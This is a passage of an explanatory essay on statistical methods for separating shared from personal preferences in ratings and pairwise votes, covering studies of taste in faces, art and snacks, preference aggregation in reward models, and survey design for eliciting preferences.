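Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to abstract art. They recruited 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, and to rate them all again a week later. About half the women, chosen at random, rated according to their own taste, with these results:

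| | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item variance | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Person-by-item variance | 1.34 | 0.68 |
| Person variance | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Noise variance | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Shared share | 26% | 64% |

By the agreement formula given earlier, a perfect population ranking would match one woman's taste on about 67% of pairs of artworks and 79% of pairs of faces. From the first round alone, the shared part of taste would have appeared to be roughly 19% for artworks and 50% for faces, so it would have been easy to conclude that half of taste in faces is private.

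Leder and colleagues report that private taste accounts for about 75% of stable taste in artworks and 40% in faces. The person-by-item part was 47% of all the variance in the ratings for artworks and 26% for faces. They gave no margins of error, because they knew of no satisfactory way to calculate them, but the gap between art and faces is large. It would have been almost invisible from alpha alone, which was 0.92 for the artworks and above 0.98 for the faces.

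The other half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as they thought people in general would. For faces, they seemed to know what others like. Their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the first group's, and the shared portion rose to 73%. For artworks, the correlation was 0.64 and the shared portion rose only to 32%. The item variance hardly changed, while the noise variance increased from 0.65 to 0.79. Asking people to guess the popular choice might therefore work for faces, but for abstract art it seems to replace some of their own taste with uncertainty.

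Other kinds of art and design show a similar pattern, though abstract paintings could be an extreme case. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that people agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about paintings and architecture. Retest reliability was similar for all four, so noise cannot explain the difference. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, lists agreement as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. These percentages come from correlations between pairs of people, so they are not directly comparable with the 26% and 64% in the table.

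The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), where Edward Vessel works, suggests that people may not share tastes in art and architecture because the features of these things have no clear relevance for most people. This may be partly right, but the division between nature and culture doesn't fully explain the differences, since the level of agreement about landscapes is much closer to that for architecture than to that for faces.

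### Why the share changes with the items and the question

The shared share depends on who is asked, what they are asked and which items they rate. In the sushi survey, the item variance was 0.2 and the person-by-item variance was 0.3, giving a shared share of 40%. Adding an equal number of stale pieces that everyone likes two points less would raise the item variance by 1.0, to 1.2. The shared share would then be 80%, although nobody's taste in fresh sushi had changed.

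The same thing probably happens with faces. Kramer and colleagues found a b₁ of 0.31 for the attractiveness of strangers, well below the 0.49 in Hönekopp's first experiment. They point out that the people in their photographs were about 20 to 70 years old, while those in his were 16 to 37. Student raters tend to agree that older faces are less attractive, which would increase the item variance. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that more diverse sets of faces increase the shared variance, as does asking for a yes or no instead of a rating on a multi-point scale.

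The question itself matters even more. Kramer and colleagues collected ratings of six traits, with ten students for each trait, and calculated these shared shares for strangers' faces:

| Trait | Shared share |
|---|---|
| Age | 82% |
| Gender (feminine to masculine) | 79% |
| Attractiveness | 69% |
| Trustworthiness | 59% |
| Dominance | 45% |
| Resemblance to a parent | 18% |

The order is believable, but ten people per trait is a small sample, and the students rated everything twice in the same session, so they might have remembered their first ratings. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also found that people largely agree when judging age and gender from faces, and that shared and individual contributions were about equal for attractiveness.

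Kramer and colleagues give a second set of estimates, calculated by squaring the average correlation between two people. For attractiveness this gives 37% instead of 69%. The squared figure is too low for this purpose because, when two people's ratings contain the same component, the correlation between them is already a proportion of variance, as in the sushi example. The squared figure also counts noise as disagreement.

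Any single figure for a population is an average, and some people have much more conventional tastes than others. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people to rate 88 pictures of everyday scenes and objects and 88 everyday sounds, and repeated the study with another 100. They compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. In the first group, the correlations for pictures ranged from 0.32 to 0.84. People with unusual taste in pictures also tended to have unusual taste in sounds, with a correlation of 0.24 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Random answering could produce the same pattern, so the researchers repeated some items to measure how consistent each person was, and the link remained after they adjusted for this. A population ranking may therefore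 repeatedly suit the same people badly.

### When preferences change or people have none

So far, noise has meant any difference between the two rounds. Some of those differences could be real changes of mind, and the time between rounds determines how many of these changes are counted as noise.

Suppose half of the noise variance of 0.2 in the sushi survey comes from moods that last all day. If people rate the sushi again an hour later, their moods will be the same in both rounds and will look like personal taste. The person-by-item variance will then be 0.4, and the shared portion of taste will be 0.2/0.6, or 33%. If the second round is a week later, the moods will count as noise, and the shared portion will be 40%. The 33% figure is better for a restaurant recommending tonight's dinner, which could make good use of people's moods, while the 40% figure is better for a company planning a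 monthly delivery.

Preferences on serious matters also vary from day to day. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how long they had been waiting and how many children depended on them. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, an average of 6% to 20% of answers departed from the person's usual choice, depending on the comparison. Someone who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time will, when asked the same question twice, give two different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

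People were less consistent on difficult comparisons. Their consistency was also linked to how long they deliberated and how many factors they considered. Keswani and colleagues take these links as a sign that the changes were not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, because they defined a comparison as difficult when a person's scores for the two patients were close. Random noise affects close comparisons most, even when preferences never change. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the lower-scored patient 12% of the time when her scores differ by 2, and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

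There is better evidence that people changed how they weighed the patients' features. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some people relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or working out what they really thought, which would favour their later ones. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot settle this, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

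Some people may have no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a serious problem for the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues had little relation to the answers they gave at other times, which suggested that many had no settled opinion.

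Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which the same person had rated the same exchange with a chatbot more than once. One person had rated an ordinary greeting and its reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They found 44 cases in which two ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% |
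| A preference formed on the spot | 32% |
| A mistake or misunderstanding of the task | 9% |
| A real preference that had not yet settled | 2% |

These percentages don't measure how common such problems are among ratings in general, because the 44 cases were all inconsistent by definition. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

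A second dataset, in which people rated how harmful requests were, gives a better idea of how often people are inconsistent. It contained three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, and in 17% of cases a person's ratings for the two versions were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale.

Answers with no preference behind them increase σ² but don't change s² or p², provided that the errors average out. In the harm ratings, the errors may not have averaged out. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between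 consistency and high scores could come from the limits of the scale. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters would mostly remove lenient people and distort the population ranking instead of correcting it.

Repeating a question does not reveal whether people interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer with perfect consistency, and the difference between them would be counted in the person-by-item variance even if they wanted the same things from a chatbot. Similarly, the students who compared faces with their own parents were answering different questions that had the same wording. The remedy is to define the question more clearly or to interview a few people about how they understood it.

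### Designing a pilot

A pilot study should resemble the eventual decision as closely as possible, with the same kinds of people, the same form of question and a realistic set of items. Leder and colleagues included equal numbers of liked and disliked artworks because Hönekopp had warned that a very uniform set can exaggerate private taste. This is sensible in a study of taste in general, but a caterer choosing from twelve good dishes needs to know how much of the guests' taste is shared for those twelve. Adding a few bad dishes would make the guests seem more alike than they are in their preferences among the good ones.

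If the items are a sample from a larger collection, such as films from a catalogue, the study needs to include enough of them. The table below gives approximate standard errors for a shared share of 40%, assuming the variances from the sushi example and two full rounds of ratings.

| People | Items | Standard error of the shared share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 8.2 percentage points |
| 500 | 20 | 7.8 percentage points |
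| 50 | 80 | 4.0 percentage points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the error, because 20 films give only a rough estimate of how much films in general differ in popularity, however well the researcher measures each one. Quadrupling the number of films halves the error. If the 20 items are the only ones of interest, the researcher doesn't need to generalise beyond them, and 50 people are enough for a standard error of about 3 points.

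Rating all 80 items twice is tiring, so each person can repeat a random subset instead. If 50 people each repeat 20 items, the researcher has 1,000 pairs of ratings, enough to estimate the noise variance with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. The repeated items should be in a new order, and it helps not to mention the second round in advance, which Kramer and colleagues kept secret so that students would not try to memorise their answers. People who look quickly through all the items before the first round can decide how to use the scale, so they are less likely to become stricter or more generous as they go along.

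The gap between rounds should match how long the decision has to last. If only a week is practical but the decision will stand for a year, the pilot will count some passing preferences as stable and overestimate personal taste. If it is unclear how quickly tastes change, a few items can appear twice in the first session and again in the second. If answers differ more between sessions than within the first, the excess is an estimate of how much preferences changed.

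Some participants also drop out before each return visit. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 of those completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. A two-round pilot needs only one return visit, but it should still recruit extra participants. The researcher should compare the first-round ratings of people who returned and people who did not, since those who return may have stronger or more settled tastes than the rest of the population.

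## What pairwise votes hide about disagreement

Many surveys use pairwise comparisons instead of ratings because they are easy to answer, and often keep only the vote totals. But populations that disagree in very different ways can produce identical totals.

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, give an example with three alternatives, a, b and c. In a mixed group, all six possible rankings are equally common. In a divided group, half the people rank a first and half rank it last, with b and c in random order:

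| Ranking | Mixed group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| b, a, c | 1/6 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1/6 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| c, b, a | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Every pairwise vote splits 50-50 in both groups, however many people take part. But a third of the mixed group puts option a in second place, while nobody in the divided group does. Asking people to pick their favourite of the three would reveal the difference, since a would get a third of the votes in the mixed group and half in the divided group.

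### The plurality matrix

Ouaguenouni and colleagues organise this information in a table they call the plurality matrix. For every set of two or more alternatives, it gives the proportion of people who would rank each member of the set first. Pairwise votes fill in only the rows for sets of two.

Some common measures of disagreement need the rows for sets of three. One is rank variance, the variance of an alternative's position across people. With three alternatives, a's position is 3 minus the number of rivals that a person ranks below it. The variance of that number depends on how often the same person ranks a above both b and c, which is how often a comes first among the three. If p_ab is the proportion who prefer a to b, and p_abc is the proportion who put a first of the three, then

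variance = p_ab(1 − p_ab) + p_ac(1 − p_ac) + 2(p_abc − p_ab × p_ac)

All the pairwise proportions are 1/2, so the variance is 1/4 + 1/4 + 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 2/3 in the mixed group and 1/4 + 1/4 + 2(1/2 − 1/4) = 1 in the divided group.

Another measure, divisiveness, compares *a*'s average position among people who prefer it to a particular rival with its average position among those who don't, then averages the difference over all rivals. Divisiveness is 4/3 in the mixed group and 2 in the divided one.

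Divisiveness and rank variance can give different results. Suppose there are 15 alternatives, and 5% of people rank alternative a first while everyone else ranks it last. Its divisiveness is 14, the same as if the population were split in half, but its rank variance is 9.3 rather than 49. Divisiveness is better for detecting a small group that strongly favours a, and rank variance is better for measuring how widely people disagree about it.

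Even choices among three alternatives can miss differences between populations. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that, for any set size, two populations can match on all sets up to that size and differ on larger ones. In one of their examples, alternative a is equally likely to be in any of five positions in one population, while in the other it takes those positions with probabilities of 15%, 35%, 5%, 25% and 20%. Only sets of four or more distinguish the two populations. But a's share of first places among four alternatives differs only slightly, at 25% and 23.75%, and most surveys would be too small to detect this.

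### When pairs are enough

Pairwise votes do determine the whole matrix if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the alternatives lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Suppose 30% of people prefer mild curry to medium, and 60% prefer medium to hot. Anyone who prefers mild to medium must also prefer medium to hot, so mild is the favourite of 30%, medium of another 30% and hot of the remaining 40%. The analyst has to know the order of the alternatives along the line in advance, which is easy for curry but hard for most collections of films or political proposals.

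Pairwise votes are also enough under the Plackett-Luce model, because they determine the worth of each alternative, and the worths determine the probability of every ranking. But the model uses one set of worths for everybody, so it assumes there are no opposing camps. If it were fitted to the divided group's pairwise votes, it would predict that a third of people put a first, when half do. Asking a few questions with three options is an easy way to check this assumption.

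Ouaguenouni and colleagues propose two ways of asking such questions. In a chain, a person compares two alternatives, then compares the winner with a third, and so on. In a ranking, the person puts the whole set in order. A chain of three alternatives takes two comparisons but covers only one trio, while a ranking of ten covers all 120 trios.

By their formula, about 1,900 answers per trio are enough to estimate every trio's proportions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all of them are that close. Collecting that many answers requires about 230,000 people if each completes one chain, but only 1,900 if each ranks all ten, which takes roughly 22 comparisons per person. Estimating only one trio's proportions requires about 1,000 people.

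Deducing extra comparisons from a chain gives biased results. Suppose half of people rank a, c, b and half rank b, c, a, so that half prefer c to a. When someone's favourite is a, it wins the chain, and the analyst can always deduce that she prefers a to c. When her favourite is b, the analyst can deduce that she prefers c to a only if those two are compared first, which happens one time in three. Counting every deduction would therefore put support for c over a at 25% instead of 50%. The analyst should use only the result of the opening comparison and the winner at each later stage.

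### What a pooled model estimates

Analysts who have only pairwise votes often fit one Bradley-Terry model to all of them. When people differ, the result may not match the majority's preferences. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, and B beats C by five to none. An alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets across all its pairwise comparisons:

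| Alternative | Votes | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 against B, 3 against C | 6 |
| B | 2 against A, 5 against C | 7 |
| C | 2 against A, 0 against B | 2 |

The majority prefers A to either rival, but B has the highest Borda score and comes first in the Bradley-Terry fit. The fitted worths are about 1.36 for B, 1 for A and 0.29 for C. They imply that 58% of voters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B.

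This happens because the best-fitting worths make each alternative's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If every pair gets the same number of votes, an alternative with a higher worth always has more expected wins, so the worths rank the alternatives in the same order as the Borda scores. The two orders can differ when some pairs get more votes than others. If ten times as many people voted on A and B as on each of the other pairs, with the same percentages, A would come first.

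Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought this point into research on human feedback for language models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model that can give any response any score will rank responses by Borda score if it is trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. This holds whatever "hidden context" affects people's answers, meaning information the model doesn't have, such as who is answering. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results that did not consider hidden context.

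Borda scores are a reasonable way to make a joint decision. B is nobody's last choice, while two of the five voters rank A last. But the developer of a reward model may not realise that the training procedure applies a voting rule, or that the rule has awkward properties. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two, so the order of A and B depends on an alternative that nobody ranks first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Voters can also gain by lying. If A's three supporters falsely put B last, B's score falls to 4 and A wins.

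Pairwise votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10 points. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the vote is 80-20 against. If the 20% gained only 1 point each, the average user would lose 0.6 points, but the vote would be the same. No method can always use comparisons alone to rank options correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data.

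Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled order does match the order of average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The simple form used earlier meets this requirement when p² and σ² are the same for every alternative. The population ranking is then correct, but the pooled model treats personal taste as noise, so it does not show whether tastes differ.

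Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of just one. They tested it on comparisons in which people had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, differences between the responses' average scores explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. Mixing the two standards therefore had a detectable effect. But random answers also widen the range of scores, so a wide range doesn't show whether people have different standards or are simply inconsistent.

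### Random, divided or undecided

A vote total, such as the 52% majority for tuna, cannot show whether people answer at random or are permanently divided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that nobody has a preference but the survey makes them choose.

Averaging out the disagreement makes sense if it is random, personalising if people are divided, and asking a different question if they are undecided. Choosing between these responses requires more than anonymous votes.

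Saravanan and colleagues count each vote for tuna as +1 and each vote for shrimp as −1. They define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance across people of the average vote each person would give if asked many times. It is 0 when everyone has the same average, and 1 when half the people always vote for tuna and the other half always vote for shrimp. Let μ be the average vote across everyone, and α the proportion of answers that express no preference. μ can be calculated from the votes, but τ can be anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ². For a 70-30 vote, μ is 0.4, so τ could be as high as 0.84. For a 95-5 vote, τ can be at most 0.19, because few votes go against the majority.

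Asking some people the same question twice reveals τ, by a binary version of the method used earlier to split ratings into components. The calculation is simple:

chance that two people disagree − chance that one person disagrees with herself = τ/2

If the vote is 50-50, two people chosen at random disagree half the time. If people contradict themselves 20% of the time when asked again, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.6, so most of the disagreement is persistent. With 400 people answering twice, the standard error of the estimate of τ would be about 0.04.

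Repeating a comparison does not distinguish someone whose preference fluctuates from someone who has no preference and guesses. To measure α, the survey has to let people decline to choose. Even then, someone might decline because the options seem equally good, because they are too different to compare, or because the person objects to the question.

The method assumes that people without a preference, when forced to choose, pick at random with equal odds, and that their second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. If people remember their first answer, or if those without a preference always pick the option on the left, indecision will look like a stable preference. Leaving a gap between the two questions and swapping the positions of the options should reduce both problems. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data designed to match the theory, so it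 is not yet clear how much these problems matter with real people.

Repeated answers from the same person show how much people differ on a question, but not what types of people there are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies how to recover the types when each person answers only once. It assumes a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights, every pairwise vote is 50-50, as it would be if nobody cared about any of the features.

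One choice among three responses per person can distinguish these populations. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with lengths of −1, 0 and 1. Half the users have a weight of 2 on length and half have a weight of −2, and they choose according to the Plackett-Luce formula:

| Response | Users who like length | Users who dislike length | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2% | 87% | 44% |
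| Medium | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Long | 87% | 2% | 44% |

If nobody cared about length, each response would get a third of the votes. The medium response gets fewer, which shows that users are split over length, even though it ties with each of the others in a pairwise vote. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that such choices can reveal the full distribution of weights, given unlimited users and enough variety in the responses.

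They conclude that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. If each person made several comparisons and the researcher knew who gave each answer, the two types in this example would also show up in pairwise data, because someone who picked the longer response once would usually pick the longer one again.

### Opposing tastes in snacks

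John Clithero's snack experiment, mentioned earlier, shows how useful repeats can be. He asked 31 people to choose once between each pair of 17 snacks. Differing tastes could explain the odd pattern among KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks. *Is Complexity the Problem?* shows that 42% of all trios, and 99% of all sets of five, have vote shares that would be impossible if everyone had the same preferences and choices depended only on how much they liked each snack. Differing tastes could explain every one of these sets too.

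This explanation fitted the vote shares for all 6,188 sets of five snacks in the experiment. It isn't so flexible that it would fit any result, because only 4.8% of randomly generated vote shares for five snacks would be compatible with it.

More direct evidence comes from another part of the experiment, in which people said whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. They answered ten times for each snack:

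| Prefer Fruit Snacks to 3 Musketeers? | Prefer M&M's to 3 Musketeers? | People |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | Always no | 9 |
| Always no | Always yes | 6 |
| Always yes | Always yes | 7 |
| Always no | Always no | 4 |
| Any other pattern | | 5 |

Nine people consistently put Fruit Snacks above 3 Musketeers and 3 Musketeers above M&M's, and six had the reverse order. The 58% majority for M&M's over Fruit Snacks therefore hid two groups with opposite and apparently firm tastes. If their direct choices between the two followed these orders just as consistently, only six of these 15 people chose M&M's, so 12 of the other 16 must have done so to produce that majority.

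The repeated questions compared each snack with the same chocolate bar, so they don't show how consistently people would choose between M&M's and Fruit Snacks. People may also have remembered their earlier answers, but memory alone would not explain why so many of them started with opposite preferences.

### What to record

The most useful thing to record, and the easiest, is an anonymous code that shows which answers came from the same person. Without it, nobody can compare a person's answers or find out which preferences occur together. *Is Complexity the Problem?* also reanalyses an image-similarity experiment with 192,000 judgements, but the public data do not show which judgements came from the same person. The reanalysis could therefore test whether differing tastes might explain the totals, but could not look for the people who had those tastes.

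Most survey questions can remain ordinary pairwise comparisons, while a few hundred people answer some of them twice and can say they have no preference. These extra questions are most informative for close votes, where it is hardest to tell the kind of disagreement from the totals. When alternatives nearly tie in every pair, the survey should also ask some people to choose among three, and record which options they saw and which one they picked.

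## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

A survey limited to 1,000 answers about tuna could ask 1,000 people one question each or 100 people ten questions each. The better choice depends on whether the survey is meant to produce a population ranking or to learn individual preferences.

Suppose N people each answer n times. The average of all their answers differs from tuna's shared value by an error with variance

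(p² + σ²/n)/N

The average of one person's own answers differs from her own liking by an error with variance σ²/n. With σ² at 1, the two designs compare like this:

| Personal variance p² | Design | Error variance of the population average | Error variance of one person's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people, once each | 0.0020 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 100 people, ten times each | 0.0110 | 0.1 |
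| 0.05 | 1,000 people, once each | 0.00105 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 100 people, ten times each | 0.0015 | 0.1 |

For a fixed total of T answers, the error variance of the population average is (n × p² + σ²)/T. Repeating a question therefore never improves that average, and it does harm in proportion to p². If tastes differ a lot, ten answers from Aiko mostly repeat her own taste. If people largely agree, her ten answers are almost as useful as one answer from each of ten people. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for tests of language models, with prompts in place of people. For a fixed number of responses, the most precise design uses as many prompts as possible and collects one response to each.

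Repeats do make the estimate of one person's taste much more precise, but this matters less when p² is small. With p² at 0.05, the population average is already a good guide to what Aiko likes, with an error variance of about 0.05. Her own average doesn't beat it until she has answered more than 20 times. With p² at 1, two answers are enough. (A weighted average of the two, known as shrinkage, does better than either.)

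Finding a new person often costs more than asking someone another question. *Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2019) uses the same variance formula to plan psychology experiments. In all eight kinds of experiment it covers, answers varied more within a person than between people, which is when repeats help most. One was a gambling task in which 504 people chose cards from four decks. Raising the number of choices per person from 5 to 40 halved the number of people needed to detect the same effect, from 400 to 200, but increased the total number of choices from 2,000 to 8,000. People also learned which decks were better as they played, so their later choices were not simply repeats of the earlier ones.

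If recruiting a person costs as much as c answers, the best number of answers per person for estimating a population average is √(c × σ²/p²). If c is 10 and σ² is 1, that is about 3 answers when p² is 1 and about 14 when p² is 0.05. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which researchers can spend an extra $5,000 on more respondents or more measures of the same underlying outcome. The best use of the money is one more measure and 400 more respondents if the measures are reliable, or two more measures and 300 more respondents if they are unreliable.

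Asking someone about a different alternative is much more useful than repeating a question. In the earlier sushi example, the person-by-item variance was 0.3, the noise variance 0.2 and the person variance 0.3. If 100 people rate tuna and another 100 rate shrimp, the difference between the two averages has an error variance of 2 × 0.8/100, or 0.016. If the same 100 people rate both, any tendency to give high scores cancels out, and the error variance falls to 2 × 0.5/100, or 0.010, with half as many people.

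### Why some people should answer twice

Even a survey for a population ranking needs some repeats, because without them the analyst cannot separate p² from σ² to find out how well the ranking describes individual members. The repeats need not make the population average much less precise. Suppose p² and σ² are both 1, and 200 people answer twice while 600 answer once, for a total of 1,000 answers. If the analyst gives slightly more weight to the people who answered twice, the error variance of the population average is 0.0023, compared with 0.0020 when 1,000 people answer once. The 200 pairs also give an estimate of σ² with a standard error of about 10%.

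Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a similar result for pairwise comparisons. As in the model of Chidambaram and colleagues, a voter's utility for an alternative is a weighted sum of its features. With enough voters, one comparison from each is sufficient to identify the alternative with the highest average utility, but not how widely utilities vary. For example, if half the voters have the opposite weights to the other half, one alternative might delight half of them and appal the rest while another leaves everyone indifferent, yet votes on both would split 50-50.

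Two different comparisons from each voter are enough to recover the full distribution of weights. Asking each voter a single question about whether they strongly prefer one option is also enough, provided that "strongly" means the same to everyone.

These results do not contradict the earlier example of college applicants and Pell Grants, in which votes could not reveal average utility because a minority cared much more than the majority. Ge and colleagues give every voter's weights the same overall size, so nobody can care ten times as much as anyone else. They also assume that the survey can construct a comparison to test any combination of features. Their main proofs assume consistent voters, and the extension to inconsistent ones relies on a formula for the inconsistency, such as Bradley-Terry. Asking some people exactly the same question twice is a way to check such a formula.

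### How the 2013 algorithm works

So far the respondents have been interchangeable. If a survey already knows people's ages and incomes, it can also choose among them. Azari Soufiani and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this one person at a time. It starts with full rankings from a few people chosen at random, then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the model to all the rankings so far, to get the most probable values of the intrinsic utilities δ_j and the table of weights B.
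2. Approximate the uncertainty about those values with a normal distribution. Its spread comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the rankings narrow down each value.
3. For each person not yet asked, calculate how much information a ranking from someone with her attributes would be expected to add, and give her a score.
4. Ask the person with the highest score for a full ranking, and remove her from the list of candidates.

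Fitting the model is difficult because a ranking shows the order of someone's utilities but not their sizes. The algorithm estimates the sizes by simulation. For each reported ranking, it draws many sets of utilities that would have produced that ranking and averages them. It then adjusts δ_j and B to fit the averages, and repeats the process. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that for common types of noise, including the normal distribution, the fit has only one peak, so the procedure can't get stuck on a lower one. But the rankings must connect all the alternatives. If everyone in the first batch puts sea urchin last, for example, lowering its δ always improves the fit, unless the analyst's starting assumptions limit how low it can go.

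The algorithm chooses only whom to ask, since everyone gives a full ranking. According to the paper, it could be extended to pairwise comparisons or to questions about people's top few choices. An earlier method by Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues chose which pair to ask about next without considering who would answer.

The algorithm also asks each person only once. Aiko and Ben, who have the same age and income, get identical scores, and Ben's dislike of shrimp still counts as noise. In the paper, elicitation for personalised choice means learning how recorded attributes relate to preferences, not learning about one person by asking her more questions.

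### Scoring a respondent

The scores in step 3 can be based on D-optimality or E-optimality, two standard criteria in the design of experiments. The paper also adds a new criterion for each type of ranking.

An example shows how they differ. Suppose there are only two kinds of sushi, tuna and shrimp, and age is the only recorded attribute. The unknowns are a, the average preference for tuna over shrimp, and b, the change in that preference for each standard deviation of age. The current estimates are 0.5 for a and −0.6 for b. The answers so far provide 4 units of information about a and 10 about b, so the estimates have variances of 1/4 and 1/10. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each new person reports the size of her preference, with a noise variance of 1, instead of just ranking the two kinds.

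A person whose age is x standard deviations above average adds 1 unit of information about a, x² about b, and x about the two jointly. The totals form a small table called the information matrix. There are two candidates, one of average age and one two standard deviations older:

| | Average age | Two standard deviations older |
|---|---|---|
| First row of the matrix | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Second row of the matrix | 0, 10 | 2, 14 |

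D-optimality picks the person who gives the matrix the largest determinant, which for a two-by-two matrix is the product of the main diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. This makes the region of plausible values for a and b as small as possible. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes the aim as small joint uncertainty, which suits someone who cares about all the unknowns at once.

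Under E-optimality, we choose the person who makes the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix largest. This eigenvalue is the information about the combination of a and b that the answers have estimated least precisely.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues propose a criterion for social choice that concerns only the order of the alternatives. For each pair of alternatives, it divides the estimated difference between their δ values by the standard deviation of that estimate, as in a t-test. With two alternatives, this is |a| divided by the standard deviation of a. The version for personalised choice does the same with one person's utilities, so for someone of age x it divides |a + bx| by the standard deviation of a + bx.

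| Criterion | Score for average age | Score for the older person | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 50 | 66 | older person |
| E-optimality | 5.0 | 4.6 | average age |
| Proposed, for social choice | 1.12 | 1.09 | average age |
| Proposed, for serving someone two standard deviations older | 0.90 | 1.12 | older person |

The population ranking doesn't require b, so the most useful person to ask is someone of average age, whose answer gives information about a alone. But to predict what older people want, it is better to ask an older person. D-optimality also selects an older person, because it counts information about b whether or not b is needed.

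A different weakness of E-optimality is that its choice can depend on the units. If the analyst measured age in units of two standard deviations, the smallest eigenvalues would be 2.5 for the person of average age and 3.0 for the older one, so the choice would switch to the older person. The D-optimal choice would be the same in either unit.

With more than two alternatives, the proposed criterion uses the lowest ratio among all the pairs. If the ratios are 4.0 for tuna and shrimp, 2.5 for tuna and sea urchin, and 0.5 for shrimp and sea urchin, the algorithm looks for the person whose answer would most improve the 0.5. This makes sense when the whole order matters. But if shrimp and sea urchin are almost equally popular, their ratio will stay low however many people answer, and the algorithm may keep selecting people to settle a difference that hardly matters.

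A recommender system usually has to serve many people, so the paper also defines a version that averages the personalised score over the population's attributes. Because that average is usually too hard to compute, the experiments used the social criterion for both goals. The paper reports that this criterion worked surprisingly well for individual rankings.

Anyone who implements the criterion should correct a sign. The paper defines the ratio properly in words and symbols, but the detailed formula that follows gives the denominator as

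√(Var(δ₁) + Var(δ₂) + 2 Cov(δ₁, δ₂))

This is the standard deviation of a sum. For a difference, the covariance term should be subtracted:

√(Var(δ₁) + Var(δ₂) − 2 Cov(δ₁, δ₂))

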